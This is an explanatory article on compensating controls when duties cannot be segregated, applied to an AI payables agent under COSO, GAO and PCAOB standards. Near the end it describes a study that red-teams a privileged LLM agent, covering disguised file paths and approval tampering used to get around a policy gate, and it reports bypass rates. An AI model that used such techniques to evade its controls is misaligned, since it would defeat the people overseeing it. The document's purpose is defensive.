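# Compensating controls for AI agents when duties cannot be segregated

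## What is segregation of duties, and what do small organisations use instead?

Segregation of duties is a basic rule of internal control, the procedures an organisation uses to keep its money safe and its records reliable. It divides the work on each transaction among several people so that nobody can both take an improper step and cover it up. Four jobs must stay separate: authorisation (approving the transaction), custody (holding the money or goods), recording (entering the transaction in the books) and checking (comparing the books with independent evidence). Organisations with only a handful of staff often cannot separate these jobs, so they rely on other controls, mostly checks after the event, which auditors accept within limits. A company of any size can end up in a similar position if it hands a whole process to one AI system.

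### One purchase, four jobs

Suppose a distributor buys $1,500 of shelving. The warehouse manager approves the order. A payables clerk enters the supplier's invoice in the ledger. The treasurer, who alone can move money out of the bank account, sends the payment. At the end of the month, a fourth person, who can do none of these things, compares the bank statement with the ledger. If the clerk invents an invoice, the treasurer can ask for the approved order and find that none exists. If the treasurer pays himself, the fourth person finds a withdrawal with no matching invoice.

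US federal managers work from the *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), usually called the Green Book, issued by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO says the aim of segregation is to ensure that "no one individual controls all key aspects of a transaction or event". The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a joint body of five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives, published the current version of its *Internal Control – Integrated Framework* in 2013. COSO notes that involving a second person in a transaction not only guards against theft but also makes it more likely that someone will find an honest mistake. It also notes that two employees can collude and that a senior manager can override the whole arrangement.

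Problems arise when one person holds two of the jobs. *Segregation of Duties* (2019), a handbook for small local governments from the Office of the Washington State Auditor, lists the other roles that a clerk who processes payments to suppliers should not have.

| The payables clerk also… | What the clerk could then do | Some substitutes that the Office suggests |
|---|---|---|
| creates vendor records | Set up a fictitious supplier with the clerk's own bank account, or redirect a real supplier's payments | A manager approves each new vendor; someone compares vendors' addresses with employees' addresses |
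| generates payments or has access to cheques | Make unauthorised payments, or alter the payee on a cheque | Someone else posts the cheques; a separate bank account limits the funds within reach |
| authorises payments | Make unauthorised payments | A second person reviews the payments; large transfers need a second authorisation |
| reconciles the bank account | Make an unauthorised payment and conceal it | A manager gets the statement directly from the bank; an outsider does the reconciliation |

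The Office strongly advises against letting the clerk generate or authorise payments, even with substitute controls in place. Letting the clerk reconcile the bank account makes it easier to hide theft, though it creates no new way to take money, and this concealment may be what allows a small theft to continue for years. *Addressing Internal Control Gaps* (Doyle, 2024) describes a local fire company that lost $100,000 to embezzlement. Its treasurer collected, recorded, reported on and managed the funds, and the fraud went unnoticed for a significant period.

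### Before the event and after it

COSO divides controls into two kinds by timing. A preventive control stops an error or improper act before it takes effect. A detective control finds one afterwards, so that someone can correct it. Under COSO, the discovery must come before the organisation reaches the objective at stake, such as issuing its financial reports. If someone finishes a bank reconciliation after the accounts have been issued, it has failed as a detective control over those accounts, however careful the work was.

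In the shelving purchase, the manager's approval is a preventive control and the month-end comparison is a detective one. Software can also apply preventive controls. One of COSO's sample controls for purchasing is the three-way match, in which the system compares the purchase order, the invoice and the record of goods received, and blocks the invoice if they differ by more than a set threshold. A payables manager reviews the blocked invoices daily.

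GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first, because they generally make the most cost-efficient use of resources and work against fraud and improper payments. If a preventive control would be better but management cannot put one in place, which GAO says is rare, management should strengthen its detective controls and run them faster. COSO illustrates the problem with relying heavily on detection through the example of a university with a high proportion of detective controls. Staff there spent so long repairing earlier errors that processing became slow, laborious and error-prone.

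### The usual substitutes

Small organisations mostly use detective controls instead, because they don't have the second person who would have stopped the transaction.

The classic substitute is reconciliation, in which someone outside the process compares two records of the same activity and explains every difference. For payments, the reviewer gets the statement directly from the bank so the clerk cannot alter it, matches each withdrawal to a ledger entry, and investigates any unmatched items in either record. The value of the check depends on the reviewer's independence. For bank deposits, the Office of the Washington State Auditor considers an employee independent if they have no access to the cash or the related deposits. In an office of one or two people, nobody may qualify, so the Office suggests using an elected official, a contracted accountant, or a neighbouring government willing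 to trade the service.

Management review of logs and transaction reports requires more from the reader. COSO describes managers who regularly and promptly read system reports of detailed transactions, and who also select some transactions and examine the supporting documents. Doyle recommends that management or a third party review transaction logs in the same way. The method suits small firms because, as COSO explains, the founder or leader often knows the operations, contracts and risks in depth, and so knows what to expect in a report. An owner who knows every supplier will notice an unfamiliar one. But the owner can usually override controls, so the review does not protect the firm against the owner.

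An exception report gives reviewers less to read by listing only transactions that broke a set rule or limit, for someone to investigate. The Office of the Washington State Auditor suggests one for entries posted outside working hours. Such a report catches only what its rule covers, so this one would miss a false invoice for an ordinary amount entered on a Tuesday morning.

Owner approval of large items is the main preventive control among these controls. The clerk can prepare a payment, but a second person must approve it if it exceeds a certain amount. Doyle thinks this could have prevented improper cheques in the fire company's case. In COSO's example, a purchasing manager reviews every purchase over $1 million, which helps limit the company's exposure to large errors but does not cover smaller purchases.

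In a surprise check, a manager counts the cash, inspects a bank deposit or compares the stock on the shelves with the records. The check is unannounced because someone who knew the date could make sure everything was in order that day.

Compulsory leave is based on a similar idea. The Office of the Washington State Auditor advises governments to enforce annual leave for finance staff at every level, name who will take over their work, and make clear that the work will not be held until they return. Some frauds need constant upkeep, such as when a clerk uses today's receipts to hide yesterday's missing deposit. The clerk can't do this while on leave, and the colleague covering the work sees the shortfall.

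Organisations usually combine these controls. COSO gives the example of Luther Optical, a maker of optical products with two people in its purchasing department. Each can prepare, authorise and issue purchase orders of up to $5,000 without prior review. Other staff provide the compensating checks. An inventory clerk tracks stock levels, a receiving clerk reports unusual movements such as excessive ordering, and a payables clerk matches invoices to orders and receiving reports before the company pays. The controller, who runs the accounting department, reviews an exception report of purchases priced more than 10% above the current average cost.

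Clerks with separate jobs later in the process perform three of those four controls. Luther Optical is short of people in just one department, which puts it in a much better position than the fire company. COSO's example therefore shows the fallback working where most duties are still segregated.

Some public bodies ask for less. The Massachusetts Office of the Comptroller's *How can you support segregation of duties with limited staff?* tells departments to have at least two people look at each transaction and to keep evidence of the second person's review. The same office's *Fraud Awareness Spotlight* treats the requirement as met once written or system records show that two people took part. This is a weak test, because a second signature proves only that someone signed, and an auditor deciding whether to rely on a substitute will also want to know what the signatory looked at.

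### Where the fallback comes from

The standard wording comes from COSO's 2013 framework. Under its tenth principle, on selecting controls, COSO says that "where such segregation is not practical management selects and develops alternative control activities". The accompanying text also covers cases where segregation is not cost-effective or feasible, because a small company may lack the staffing resources for ideal segregation and hiring may cost too much. Its example is a salesperson who can change the price file. If the company can't remove that access, someone with no connection to sales should periodically review which prices the salesperson changed and in what circumstances.

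The practice is older than COSO's wording of it. A University of Colorado policy (2008) already allowed a campus controller to waive segregation in writing, in rare instances, where adequate compensating controls were in place. COSO supplied wording that others could adopt. The Washington State Office of Financial Management's *Control Activities* has almost the same sentence, and so does the Green Book, where GAO gives the grounds as "limited personnel or other factors".

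In a footnote, COSO says it prefers the term "alternative controls" because "compensating controls" has taken on a narrower meaning. An alternative control meets the same objective in a different way, so no deficiency remains if it works. A compensating control, in the narrower sense, reduces the risk left by a missing or weak control. Everyday usage has not followed COSO, and the Washington handbook and Doyle call both kinds compensating controls.

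The fallback can also apply to businesses much larger than a corner shop. COSO identifies "smaller" entities by a set of characteristics, including fewer staff, many of them with a wider range of duties. It deliberately sets no revenue limit, and notes that some people would include a listed company with annual revenue of several hundred million dollars.

### When the clerk is an AI agent

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out steps through software tools with little human input. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (Emett, 2026), guidance that COSO commissioned, contrasts such systems with the older rule-based bots used in office automation. A bot follows the same predefined steps each time, whereas generative AI produces probabilistic output that can be wrong even when it is worded confidently. The tasks the guidance lists for these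 systems include matching supplier invoices to purchase orders, posting transactions, running reconciliations and following up exceptions.

An agent accumulates incompatible duties as a company gives it one permission after another, first to read the invoice mailbox, then to edit vendor records, then to post to the ledger, then to send payment instructions to the bank. Each of these tasks is reasonable to automate. Emett warns of hidden segregation conflicts in workflows that agents run, and recommends separating the power to configure an AI system from the authority to approve or review its output. This is sound advice for the people who configure and oversee the agent, but it does not by itself address an agent whose own permissions cover several of the four jobs.

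In a fictional example, a distributor's payables agent creates vendors, posts each invoice to the ledger as it matches it, and releases 400 payments per working day. The payments average $1,500, so the agent pays out $600,000 a day, or $150 million over a year of 250 working days. One controller has an hour a day to review the agent's work and, at two minutes per payment, can check 30 payments. Materiality, the size above which a misstatement could influence readers of the financial statements, is $900,000.

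The agent does three of the four jobs. It authorises, because a successful match clears an invoice for payment; COSO gives automatic approval within a set tolerance as an example of authorisation. It has custody in the relevant sense, because it can send money out of the account. It also does the recording, while the controller does the checking. A human clerk with the same powers would combine the first three rows of the Washington table, two of which the Office strongly advises against.

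This can go wrong even if the agent has no dishonest motive. Suppose a fraudster poses as a real supplier and emails the distributor to say that the supplier's bank details have changed. The agent updates the vendor record. The next invoice is genuine, the order exists and the goods have arrived, so the match succeeds and the agent pays the fraudster without anyone else having handled the transaction.

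The distributor might be able to divide these permissions, but until it does, it has fewer safeguards to fall back on than Luther Optical had. Compulsory leave has no obvious equivalent for software, unless a person takes over the payment run for a week. A payables clerk at Luther Optical compared the invoices with the orders and receiving reports before any payment went out, whereas the distributor's agent makes that comparison itself, and the next person to check is a controller who has an hour to do it.

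## What must a substitute control show before an auditor accepts it?

An auditor could accept one system doing three of the distributor's four jobs if the controller's hour of checking, along with anything else the company does, makes up for it. For companies listed in the United States, the rules for deciding this are in *AS 2201*, the standard for audits of internal control over financial reporting, which means the procedures that keep a company's published accounts reliable. It was issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for auditors and inspects their work.

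Only larger listed companies must have such an audit, according to *Considerations for Audits of Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2013), a PCAOB staff alert on how to apply the standard. The standard would not bind a private distributor, but the distributor's owner could ask the same questions.

If a company needs the audit and the auditor finds even one material weakness, the auditor must issue an adverse opinion on the company's controls. A material weakness is a deficiency or combination of deficiencies that creates a reasonable possibility that the controls will not prevent or detect a material misstatement in the annual or interim accounts.

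### Could the control work at all?

Paragraph .42 of the standard covers design. The auditor assumes that people with the necessary authority and competence operate the control exactly as prescribed, and decides whether it would then prevent or detect material errors or fraud. If it wouldn't, the control has a deficiency in design, which more diligent staff can't fix.

In a note to the paragraph, the PCAOB observes that a smaller, less complex company may have few accounting staff, struggle to segregate duties, and therefore use alternative controls to achieve its objectives. The auditor should then evaluate whether those controls are effective. The company must still meet the same objectives despite its size.

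The PCAOB does not require a company to prove that it could not have hired another clerk, whereas the University of Colorado required a written waiver. The PCAOB also does not limit alternative controls to small firms, since it accepts elsewhere in the standard that a larger, less complex company might also achieve its objectives differently. A company that has handed its payables to an agent could therefore propose alternative controls whatever its size, but it might have more trouble showing that its operations are simple. One of the PCAOB's signs of a less complex business is that senior managers are extensively involved in day-to-day activities, but the distributor's agent makes 100,000 payments a year with one controller watching for an hour a day.

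In principle, it also doesn't matter whether the control works before or after the event. Under paragraph .41, the auditor selects controls based on whether they address the risk of misstatement, regardless of their labels. A reconciliation done after payment can count as much as an approval given before it.

*Staff Views* (2009), guidance from the PCAOB's staff on auditing smaller companies, includes a worked example. A supplier of office furniture keeps key components in a locked storeroom, and the person in charge of them also has access to the related accounting records. That person could take a component and adjust the inventory record to hide the loss. The company responds with several controls:

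- The purchasing manager spot-checks the components from time to time and reconciles them to the general ledger as well as to the inventory ledger.
- Staff include the components in the year-end stock count.
- Access controls in the accounting system stop the storekeeper from entering transactions or changing the related balances in the general ledger.

The auditor watches the year-end count, inspects the paperwork for some of the spot-checks, follows up discrepancies and evaluates the access controls. The substitute control seems to depend heavily on the restriction on the general ledger. Without it, the storekeeper could take a component and alter both ledgers so that the manager's records matched the stock on the shelf. The distributor has no such restriction, because its agent posts to the ledger. Its controller would have to compare the ledger with something the agent cannot change,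 such as the bank statement.

In *Staff Views*, the PCAOB's staff share the Washington auditor's concern about the independence of whoever does a reconciliation, and they too suggest bringing in outside parties.

### Who performs the control, and how the auditor tests it

Under paragraph .44, the auditor also checks that the control operates as designed and that the person performing it has the authority and competence to do so effectively. If the person lacks either, the control has a deficiency in operation, even if the review takes place every day. At a small company, the auditor may consider the combined competence of the staff and the outside parties that assist them.

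For the distributor's controller, competence would include knowing which suppliers the company uses, what it normally buys from them, and what a fraudulent change of bank details looks like. Authority would mean being able to stop the payment run and get answers from whoever maintains the agent. A junior accountant who could only email concerns to the head of operations might spot every bad payment and still lack the authority to make the control effective.

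In paragraph .50, the PCAOB ranks four kinds of test by the evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: inquiry, observation, inspection of documents and re-performance. The auditor could ask the controller how the review works, but inquiry alone is never enough to show that a control is effective. Watching the controller do the review would be better, although people may take more care when watched. The auditor could also inspect past reports for the controller's notes and queries. The best evidence would come from repeating the review of one of those reports from scratch and checking whether the same payments stood out.

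According to the PCAOB's staff, verifying that someone signed off on a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the control is effective. A record that two people took part, which is enough under the Massachusetts comptroller's test, would therefore do little to satisfy a company's auditor. For a review by management, the auditor needs evidence of how the reviewer identified and investigated significant differences, what the reviewer concluded, and whether anyone corrected the errors.

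The staff illustrate this with a company that has four similar branches. Each month, each branch's controller compares expenses such as salaries and utilities with the previous year's and with the forecast, investigates differences above a threshold set by the chief financial officer (CFO), and discusses the results with the CFO. The auditor first considers whether last year's figures and the forecast are a sensible basis for comparison, and whether the threshold is low enough to catch errors that could be material alone or together. The auditor then repeats the analysis for selected months and compares the results with the branch controller's. The auditor also attends some of the meetings with the CFO or reads their summaries.

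That example concerns accounts that tend to be routine and predictable. The staff caution that comparisons with budgets or forecasts might not be precise enough for more complex accounts. If they aren't, the auditor may also need to test other controls.

The amount of evidence an auditor needs depends on the risk that the control will fail and that a material weakness will result. Several of the risk factors in paragraph .47 apply to a process run by an agent, including changes in the volume or nature of transactions, the judgement needed to operate the control, and how far the control relies on IT general controls, which govern access, changes and operations in the company's systems. The PCAOB generally expects an automated control to carry less risk than one performed by a person if the relevant IT general controls are effective. That expectation fits a fixed rule, such as a block on invoices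 above a set tolerance, better than it fits an agent whose output can vary.

A year without a known bad payment by the distributor's agent would not show that the controller's review works. There may have been nothing to find, or the controller may have missed it. The PCAOB requires the auditor to test a control directly, and does not let the auditor infer that it is effective because other audit work found no misstatements. A control can have some deviations and still be effective. But it must have been running long enough for the auditor to test it, so a review introduced in the last week of the year might come too late for that year's audit.

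### When a deficiency remains

*AS 2201* uses both of the terms that COSO distinguished, but at different stages of the audit. The note to paragraph .42 uses "alternative controls" for the stage when the auditor is still deciding whether the company has a deficiency. Once the auditor has found a deficiency and must judge how severe it is, the term is "compensating controls" (paragraph .68).

Suppose a fraudster persuades the distributor's agent to change a supplier's bank details. Before any change takes effect, a clerk phones the supplier on a number already on file, and the agent cannot pay the new account until the clerk has confirmed it. The call could be an alternative control for this risk. If it works reliably, the company has met the objective of paying the right party, even though the agent still handles most of the process.

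Now suppose there is no telephone call, and the clerk instead compares the ledger each month with statements from the 40 largest suppliers. If the agent has sent a large supplier's money to a fraudster, the supplier's statement will show an unpaid invoice. A redirected payment meant for a smaller supplier could go unnoticed. The deficiency remains, but the monthly comparison limits how much money could go missing undetected, so it is a compensating control.

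These two controls differ in how much of the risk they cover, not in their timing. If the clerk compared statements from every supplier soon enough to correct the accounts, that comparison could also be an alternative control for financial reporting, even though it is entirely detective. A company may therefore gain more from extending a check to cover the whole risk than from adding another partial one.

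Under paragraphs .62 to .67, the auditor judges severity by whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss a misstatement, and by how large that misstatement could be. The auditor does not have to put a percentage on the likelihood. Severity does not depend on whether a misstatement has happened, so a record without misstatements again gives the company little protection.

The distributor would start from a weak position. The PCAOB lists an asset's susceptibility to loss or fraud among the factors that affect likelihood, and few assets are easier to steal than cash in an account that software can pay from. Size depends partly on the total value of transactions exposed to the deficiency, here $150 million a year. At the average of $1,500, it would take 600 wrong payments to reach materiality of $900,000, or 0.6% of the payments the agent makes in a year. The auditor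 must also combine deficiencies that affect the same account. If the agent can both create vendors and release payments, and the company also has poor control over who can change the agent's instructions, the auditor should evaluate these problems together, even if each seems too small to matter alone.

If a compensating control works, it can change how the auditor reports the problem:

- For a material weakness, the auditor issues an adverse opinion on the company's controls and informs management and the audit committee in writing.
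- A significant deficiency is less severe but still important enough to merit the attention of those overseeing financial reporting. The auditor informs the audit committee in writing.
- For any lesser deficiency that the auditor has identified, the auditor informs management in writing and tells the audit committee of having done so.

Paragraph .70 also sets a more general test: the auditor should consider what level of detail and assurance would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs. If the deficiency might stop such officials from concluding that the company records its transactions properly, the auditor should treat this as an indicator of a material weakness, even if the company's calculation is favourable.

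### How precise must it be?

Under paragraph .68, a compensating control has a mitigating effect only if it is precise enough to prevent or detect a misstatement that could be material. Precision means how small a misstatement the control would reliably catch. A review that would catch a $50,000 error is more precise than one that would catch only errors of $500,000 or more.

Suppose the distributor's controller compares total payments with the budget each month and investigates only if they differ by more than $1.2 million. Materiality is $900,000. If the agent made $1 million of false payments in March, the controller could carry out the review correctly and still have no reason to investigate, so the review fails the precision test.

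Lowering the limit to $850,000 would not do much good. The PCAOB's staff warn that a control is less precise if it triggers investigation only of items close to materiality. Smaller errors also add up. False payments of $500,000 in March and $500,000 in April would total $1 million, though each month would be under the limit. If the same kind of error could recur every month, the limit would have to be $75,000 to keep a year's total within $900,000.

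But a $75,000 limit would not work for a comparison of total payments. The agent pays out $600,000 on an average day, so if one day's payments fell on the other side of a month-end, the difference would be eight times the limit. The controller would have to explain a difference nearly every month, almost always with an innocent cause. The staff make the general point that a control of this kind depends on someone predicting the right figure closely enough for a material error to stand out, and nobody can predict the distributor's total payments that closely.

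A more detailed review might pass. Suppose the controller instead compares the year's payments to each vendor with the amount expected from orders and past purchases, and investigates any difference above $20,000. This limit is about 2% of materiality, and an unusual amount is easier to recognise for one vendor than for the whole company, so a single false or inflated account could no longer hide a material error.

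It could still miss a large number of small errors. If the agent overpaid 46 vendors by just under $20,000 each, the total would exceed $900,000, but the controller would investigate none of the overpayments. The *Financial Audit Manual Volume 1* (2026), which GAO and a council of inspectors general (CIGIE) wrote for audits of federal agencies, defines misstatements as material if they would be likely to influence a reasonable user's judgement "individually or in the aggregate", so the individual limit is not enough on its own.

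Whether this defeats the review depends on how such errors arise. It seems difficult for a dishonest clerk to keep up 45 separate deceptions, but an agent that misread a common discount term or paid freight charges twice could make the same mistake with 45 vendors. If this is reasonably possible, the controller needs to check the total of the small differences as well as each large one. For example, the controller could investigate whenever the unexplained differences below the limit add up to more than $100,000.

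The period the limit covers also matters. If the controller applied the $20,000 limit to each month separately, overpaying four vendors by $19,000 each a month would cost the company $912,000 in a year. Using cumulative figures for the year would avoid this.

The auditor may want a lower figure than $900,000. Under the federal manual, the auditor sets "performance materiality", a portion of overall materiality allocated to particular parts of the accounts, such as line items or classes of transactions. A payment control that catches only errors at or above overall materiality leaves no room for errors elsewhere in the accounts.

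A precise review can also address the wrong risk. When the agent sends a supplier's money to a fraudster's account, the amount agrees with the order and the supplier's total for the year looks normal. The comparison by vendor would therefore show no difference, even if the limit were $20 instead of $20,000. The PCAOB's staff require the auditor to evaluate whether the compensating control addresses the same risk as the deficient one. Their example is a control over the recorded amounts owed by customers, which might not detect that some overdue customers are unlikely to pay. The distributor's review could likewise be good enough to detect inflated invoices but unable to detect altered bank details.

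The staff's other tests of precision include whether someone performs the control routinely and consistently, and whether its purpose is to catch misstatements or only to explain differences. A controller who asks the purchasing department about a variance and writes down the answer has explained the variance, but would also need to check that the answer was true to catch a misstatement.

### Why the Green Book puts prevention first

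The PCAOB's test is about published accounts, so a company can pass it and still lose money. Suppose a fraudster gets $400,000 from the distributor's agent, the controller discovers this ten days later, and the bank cannot recover the funds. If the accountants record the loss correctly before the accounts come out, there is no misstatement. The PCAOB's definition of internal control over financial reporting refers to "prevention or timely detection" of unauthorised uses of assets that could have a material effect on the accounts, so detection can be sufficient for the test, although the owner of the business may want the loss prevented.

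GAO's Green Book covers not only financial reporting but also whether an agency runs its operations well and complies with the law, which includes avoiding fraud and improper payments. GAO put more emphasis on preventive controls in the 2025 edition, which took effect for federal agencies in fiscal year 2026.

Paragraphs 10.10 to 10.13 set out how managers should choose between preventive and detective controls. GAO points out that a detective control is effective only if someone takes corrective action in time. That action might correct the individual event, for example by recovering a payment, or fix the process fault that caused it. An exception report read in January but not acted on until June is therefore of little use to the agency. The federal audit manual similarly defines a material weakness in terms of misstatements that will not be prevented, or "detected and corrected", on a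 timely basis.

GAO then asks managers to consider how likely the unwanted event is and how much harm it would do. The higher the risk, the stronger the controls should be, and managers may need both preventive and detective controls where the risk is high. If they cannot implement a better preventive control and must rely on stronger and faster detection instead, they may also speed up their monitoring of whether the controls work.

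Paragraphs 10.21 to 10.23 cover segregation of duties separately and provide for alternative controls when duties cannot be split. GAO does not explicitly connect these paragraphs to its advice on detection, but together they imply that an agency unable to split duties should first look for another preventive control. If it relies on checks after payment instead, those checks should be stronger and faster than they would otherwise have been.

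If the distributor followed the Green Book, it would first check whether someone could confirm changed bank details before payment, or whether the bank could block transfers to unfamiliar accounts. It would not start with the controller's monthly report just because that was the cheapest control to introduce.

GAO also expects the control to be precise, but measures this against management's risk tolerance. In paragraph 10.20, it defines precision as how exactly a control will prevent or detect an unwanted event, and says that a lower tolerance calls for a more precise control. Its factors for judging precision overlap with those of the PCAOB's staff. A control is generally more precise if it works on detailed figures, if someone performs it consistently and on time, and if it relates directly to the process. An agency might not tolerate a $50,000 fraudulent payment even though its auditors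 would consider the amount immaterial. Such an agency could use the distributor's review by vendor only with a much lower limit or a different design.

| Question | PCAOB, *AS 2201* | GAO, Green Book |
|---|---|---|
| What is at stake? | Reliable financial reporting | Operations, reporting and compliance |
| When can an organisation use an alternative to segregation? | Few staff is the example given; there is no separate test of necessity | When segregation is not practical, because of limited personnel or other factors |
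| Must it document why it cannot segregate? | The note on alternative controls contains no such requirement | The paragraphs on segregation contain no such requirement, though managers must document their controls in policies |
| Can checks after the event be enough? | Yes, if they address the risk and are precise enough | Possibly, but managers consider prevention first and must strengthen and speed up detection if they cannot implement a better preventive control |
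| How precise must the control be? | Enough to catch a misstatement that could be material | Enough to keep the risk within management's tolerance |

Both bodies accept monitoring as a substitute only in some circumstances, and both would want to know what errors it could catch. Neither formally requires a record of why segregation is impractical, which is a gap in a case like the distributor's. A fire company with one treasurer has an obvious staffing problem, but a company that has given one agent several permissions may have done so for convenience. A written explanation would make it easier for an auditor or director to tell whether segregation was impractical or just inconvenient.

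The Green Book says little about AI itself. GAO advises managers to design controls over an AI's data sources and processing if they rely on it to make or carry out decisions. It also says that no one person should control every critical stage of an information technology process, and gives the example of separating the design, testing and implementation of new systems. Separating these stages would help the distributor control changes to its agent, but would not help the controller identify which of yesterday's payments were wrong.

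### What inspectors have found

PCAOB audit inspectors have repeatedly criticised how auditors test reviews by management. A PCAOB staff alert summarised 2010 inspections of 309 audits by eight US firms. In 46 of them, or 15%, the firm had not obtained enough evidence to support its opinion on the company's internal control. In 39 of those 46, the firm also lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the financial statements. Inspectors found less serious problems with the auditing of controls in a further 16% of the audits.

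These figures are old, and they count inadequate audits, so some of the companies may have had good controls that their auditors failed to test. Still, the figures are a reason for caution when a company says its auditor has accepted a substitute control.

In some of these audits, firms put too much emphasis on management reviews and other detective controls without considering whether those controls addressed the risks of material misstatement. The distributor would make a similar mistake if it only added a monthly meeting about the agent. The meeting might be useful, but someone would still have to work out which errors it would reveal.

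In one case, the auditors classed some deficiencies as significant rather than as a material weakness because they had decided that compensating controls partly mitigated them. They lacked sufficient evidence that the controls were precise enough. They had even concluded that one control operated effectively although it had missed an error larger than their own materiality figure. At the distributor, the equivalent would be to discover that the monthly review had missed a $1 million error and then rely on the same review to show that the problem was under control.

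The PCAOB (2012) listed likely causes of auditors' poor work on internal control, including staff cuts and workload pressure at audit firms, too little training, and poor communication with the firms' own information system specialists. Communication with specialists would matter a great deal in an audit of the distributor, because an accountant might understand the monthly review well but know little about how the agent produces the records it relies on.

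The problem persisted after the 2013 alert. Protiviti's *PCAOB Issues Staff Update and Preview of 2019 Inspection Observations*, a consultancy's summary, again reports that auditors had not sufficiently evaluated whether controls with a review element were precise enough to prevent or detect material misstatements. The PCAOB's *Staff Update and Preview of 2021 Inspection Observations* (2022) still listed auditing of internal control among the common deficiencies. The PCAOB's *Root Cause Analysis* (2024) uses insufficient testing of management review controls as its example of a deficiency for a firm to investigate. An illustrative example doesn't show how common the problem was by then, but this one suggests that PCAOB staff expected auditors to recognise it.

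Inspectors also found auditors relying on reviews without properly testing the reports that the reviewers used. Some had not checked the logic of the queries that extracted the data. If the distributor's controller reviews a list of "all payments above $10,000", the auditor needs to know that the list contains all of them. A query that left out payments coded as refunds could keep the controller from seeing the worst transactions. Under the PCAOB's guidance, the auditor would have to test the controls over the report as well as the controller's review of it.

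## Is it impossible to split an AI agent's duties?

COSO and GAO both offer compensating controls as a fallback for organisations that cannot practically segregate duties. The distributor could give three reasons why segregation is impractical for its payables agent: it has too few people, its software gives the agent one account for everything, and approvals would slow the work down. How far each reason excuses the company depends on what the company could do about the problem.

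### Too few people

The distributor's controller would need 13 hours and 20 minutes a day to approve all 400 payments before they went out. The company can't do that with its present staff.

The company could still take away the agent's right to edit vendor records. Suppose the controller confirmed each new vendor or change of bank details by telephone, and each call took ten minutes. The controller's daily hour would cover six changes. That may be plenty for a company that mostly buys from the same suppliers, but a busy day would leave no time to review payments. The warehouse manager could make the calls instead, since they don't require an accountant.

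A small accounting team also doesn't always mean a small company. CFO Upside's *Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority* describes Garner Health, which has nearly 750 employees, including four in accounting and three in financial planning. Its chief financial officer says the company uses Claude, an AI model, for work ranging from bank reconciliations to the monthly close. The article doesn't suggest that Garner has given one agent conflicting permissions. But if a company of that size had nobody to approve a new vendor, it would be because of a staffing decision.

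### One account for everything

*Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026), a guide from the consultancy Uniqus, warns that an agent coordinating a process can hold all the conflicting duties unless the system's design prevents it. A review of user accounts may not reveal this. For example, the distributor's agent might have no direct right to edit vendor records but still be able to overwrite them by running an import tool.

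For payables, Uniqus recommends that the account processing invoices should not be able to change vendor records. Before release, a payment should require separate authorisation and pass fixed checks that the agent cannot alter or satisfy by itself.

Some accounting software already works roughly like this. In Business Central, Microsoft's business management software, each agent has its own user account. According to Microsoft, when someone schedules a task, the agent can use only the permissions that both it and that person hold. If the agent asks for help, the task continues with the permissions of whoever responds. A clerk's task could therefore gain permissions when the finance director answers the agent's question.

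Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes an agent for the same software that reads emailed invoices, matches them to vendors and drafts purchase invoices. A person must approve any new vendor, and must approve each draft before it becomes a purchase invoice. The distributor, which makes 400 payments, might find the product restrictive because it handles at most 100 emails a day. An older version of the FAQ also lists a limit of one payables agent per company. Neither limit requires the agent to hold every permission.

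A company that has already bought software with a single all-powerful account may be stuck with it for a while. It could still keep the bank login away from the agent, or ask the bank to enforce a fixed payment limit. When the contract comes up for renewal, the company can choose whether to keep the software.

Other tools allow finer divisions. *L3M* (2026) describes a system for running agents in which one agent can build a program but not run it, while another can run the program but not change it. An agent can give permissions to agents it creates, but never to itself. Some of these divisions apply to every agent, while others are patterns that users must choose to adopt.

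Splitting permissions can also fail between approval and payment. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that circumstances may change while an approved action waits in a queue. If the controller approves a payment on Monday and the agent changes the supplier's bank details on Tuesday, Monday's approval should not cover Wednesday's transfer. One remedy in the survey is to have a separate program hold the login details and carry out only the exact operation the user approved. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* reports that finance chiefs are similarly tying each approval to a specific amount, recipient and account.

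### A test of separated roles

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built a system of this kind and measured how well it worked. Jing's agent carries out commands on a computer, such as changing or deleting files, and the system divides that work among four roles:

- The planner drafts an action.
- The policy gate checks the action against fixed rules, then allows it, refuses it or asks a person.
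- The executor runs the action only if it has a valid approval.
- The auditor reviews the record of what happened.

The gate is ordinary software with 17 rules, so it doesn't need a second AI model or an employee to decide every case. The agent cannot change the gate, its rules or the record. Each approval works once and covers only the exact file the gate examined.

Jing wrote 313 test cases: 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous actions, 122 attempts to get around the rules, 31 attempts to tamper with or misuse an approval, and 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing rule file. A typical attempt to get around the rules involved writing a protected file's location in an unusual form so that the gate wouldn't recognise it. Five of the 122 attempts could never have run, so Jing left them out of the main success rate.

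| Set-up | Attempts to get around the rules that succeeded | Normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts directly | 98.3% | 100% |
| A simple gate checks the text of each command | 43.6% | 100% |
| Full design with separated roles | 30.8% | 100% |
| Full design plus a sandbox | 7.7% | 88.9% |

A sandbox is a restricted area of the computer, and the operating system blocks the agent from making changes outside it. Adding one accounts for the whole improvement from 30.8% to 7.7%, so the separation of roles accounts for only part of the final result. This suggests that a limit enforced by the bank could add a lot of protection for the distributor, even after the company has divided the agent's permissions.

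The 7.7% covers only disguised attempts. The final design's overall rate of dangerous actions wrongly allowed, a separate measure, was still 23.0%. Both figures count requests for human approval as granted. This is sensible for an agent working alone, but a person who refused some requests would lower the rates.

Jing also tried simply telling three AI models to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. Across a smaller sample of cases, 94.7% of attempts to get around the rules succeeded. The samples differ, so the comparison with 7.7% is rough. Even so, the distributor shouldn't count a written instruction such as "never change bank details without approval" as segregation while the agent can still change them.

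The tests also exposed faults that Jing had missed when reviewing the design. In an early version, someone could get a file approved and then replace its contents. Two of seven such attempts deleted a decoy file, but after a repair none of the seven ran. The same weakness in a payment system would let an agent get approval for one bank account and pay another. The shared record also lost 9.66% of its entries when two processes wrote to it at once, and lost none after Jing added a lock.

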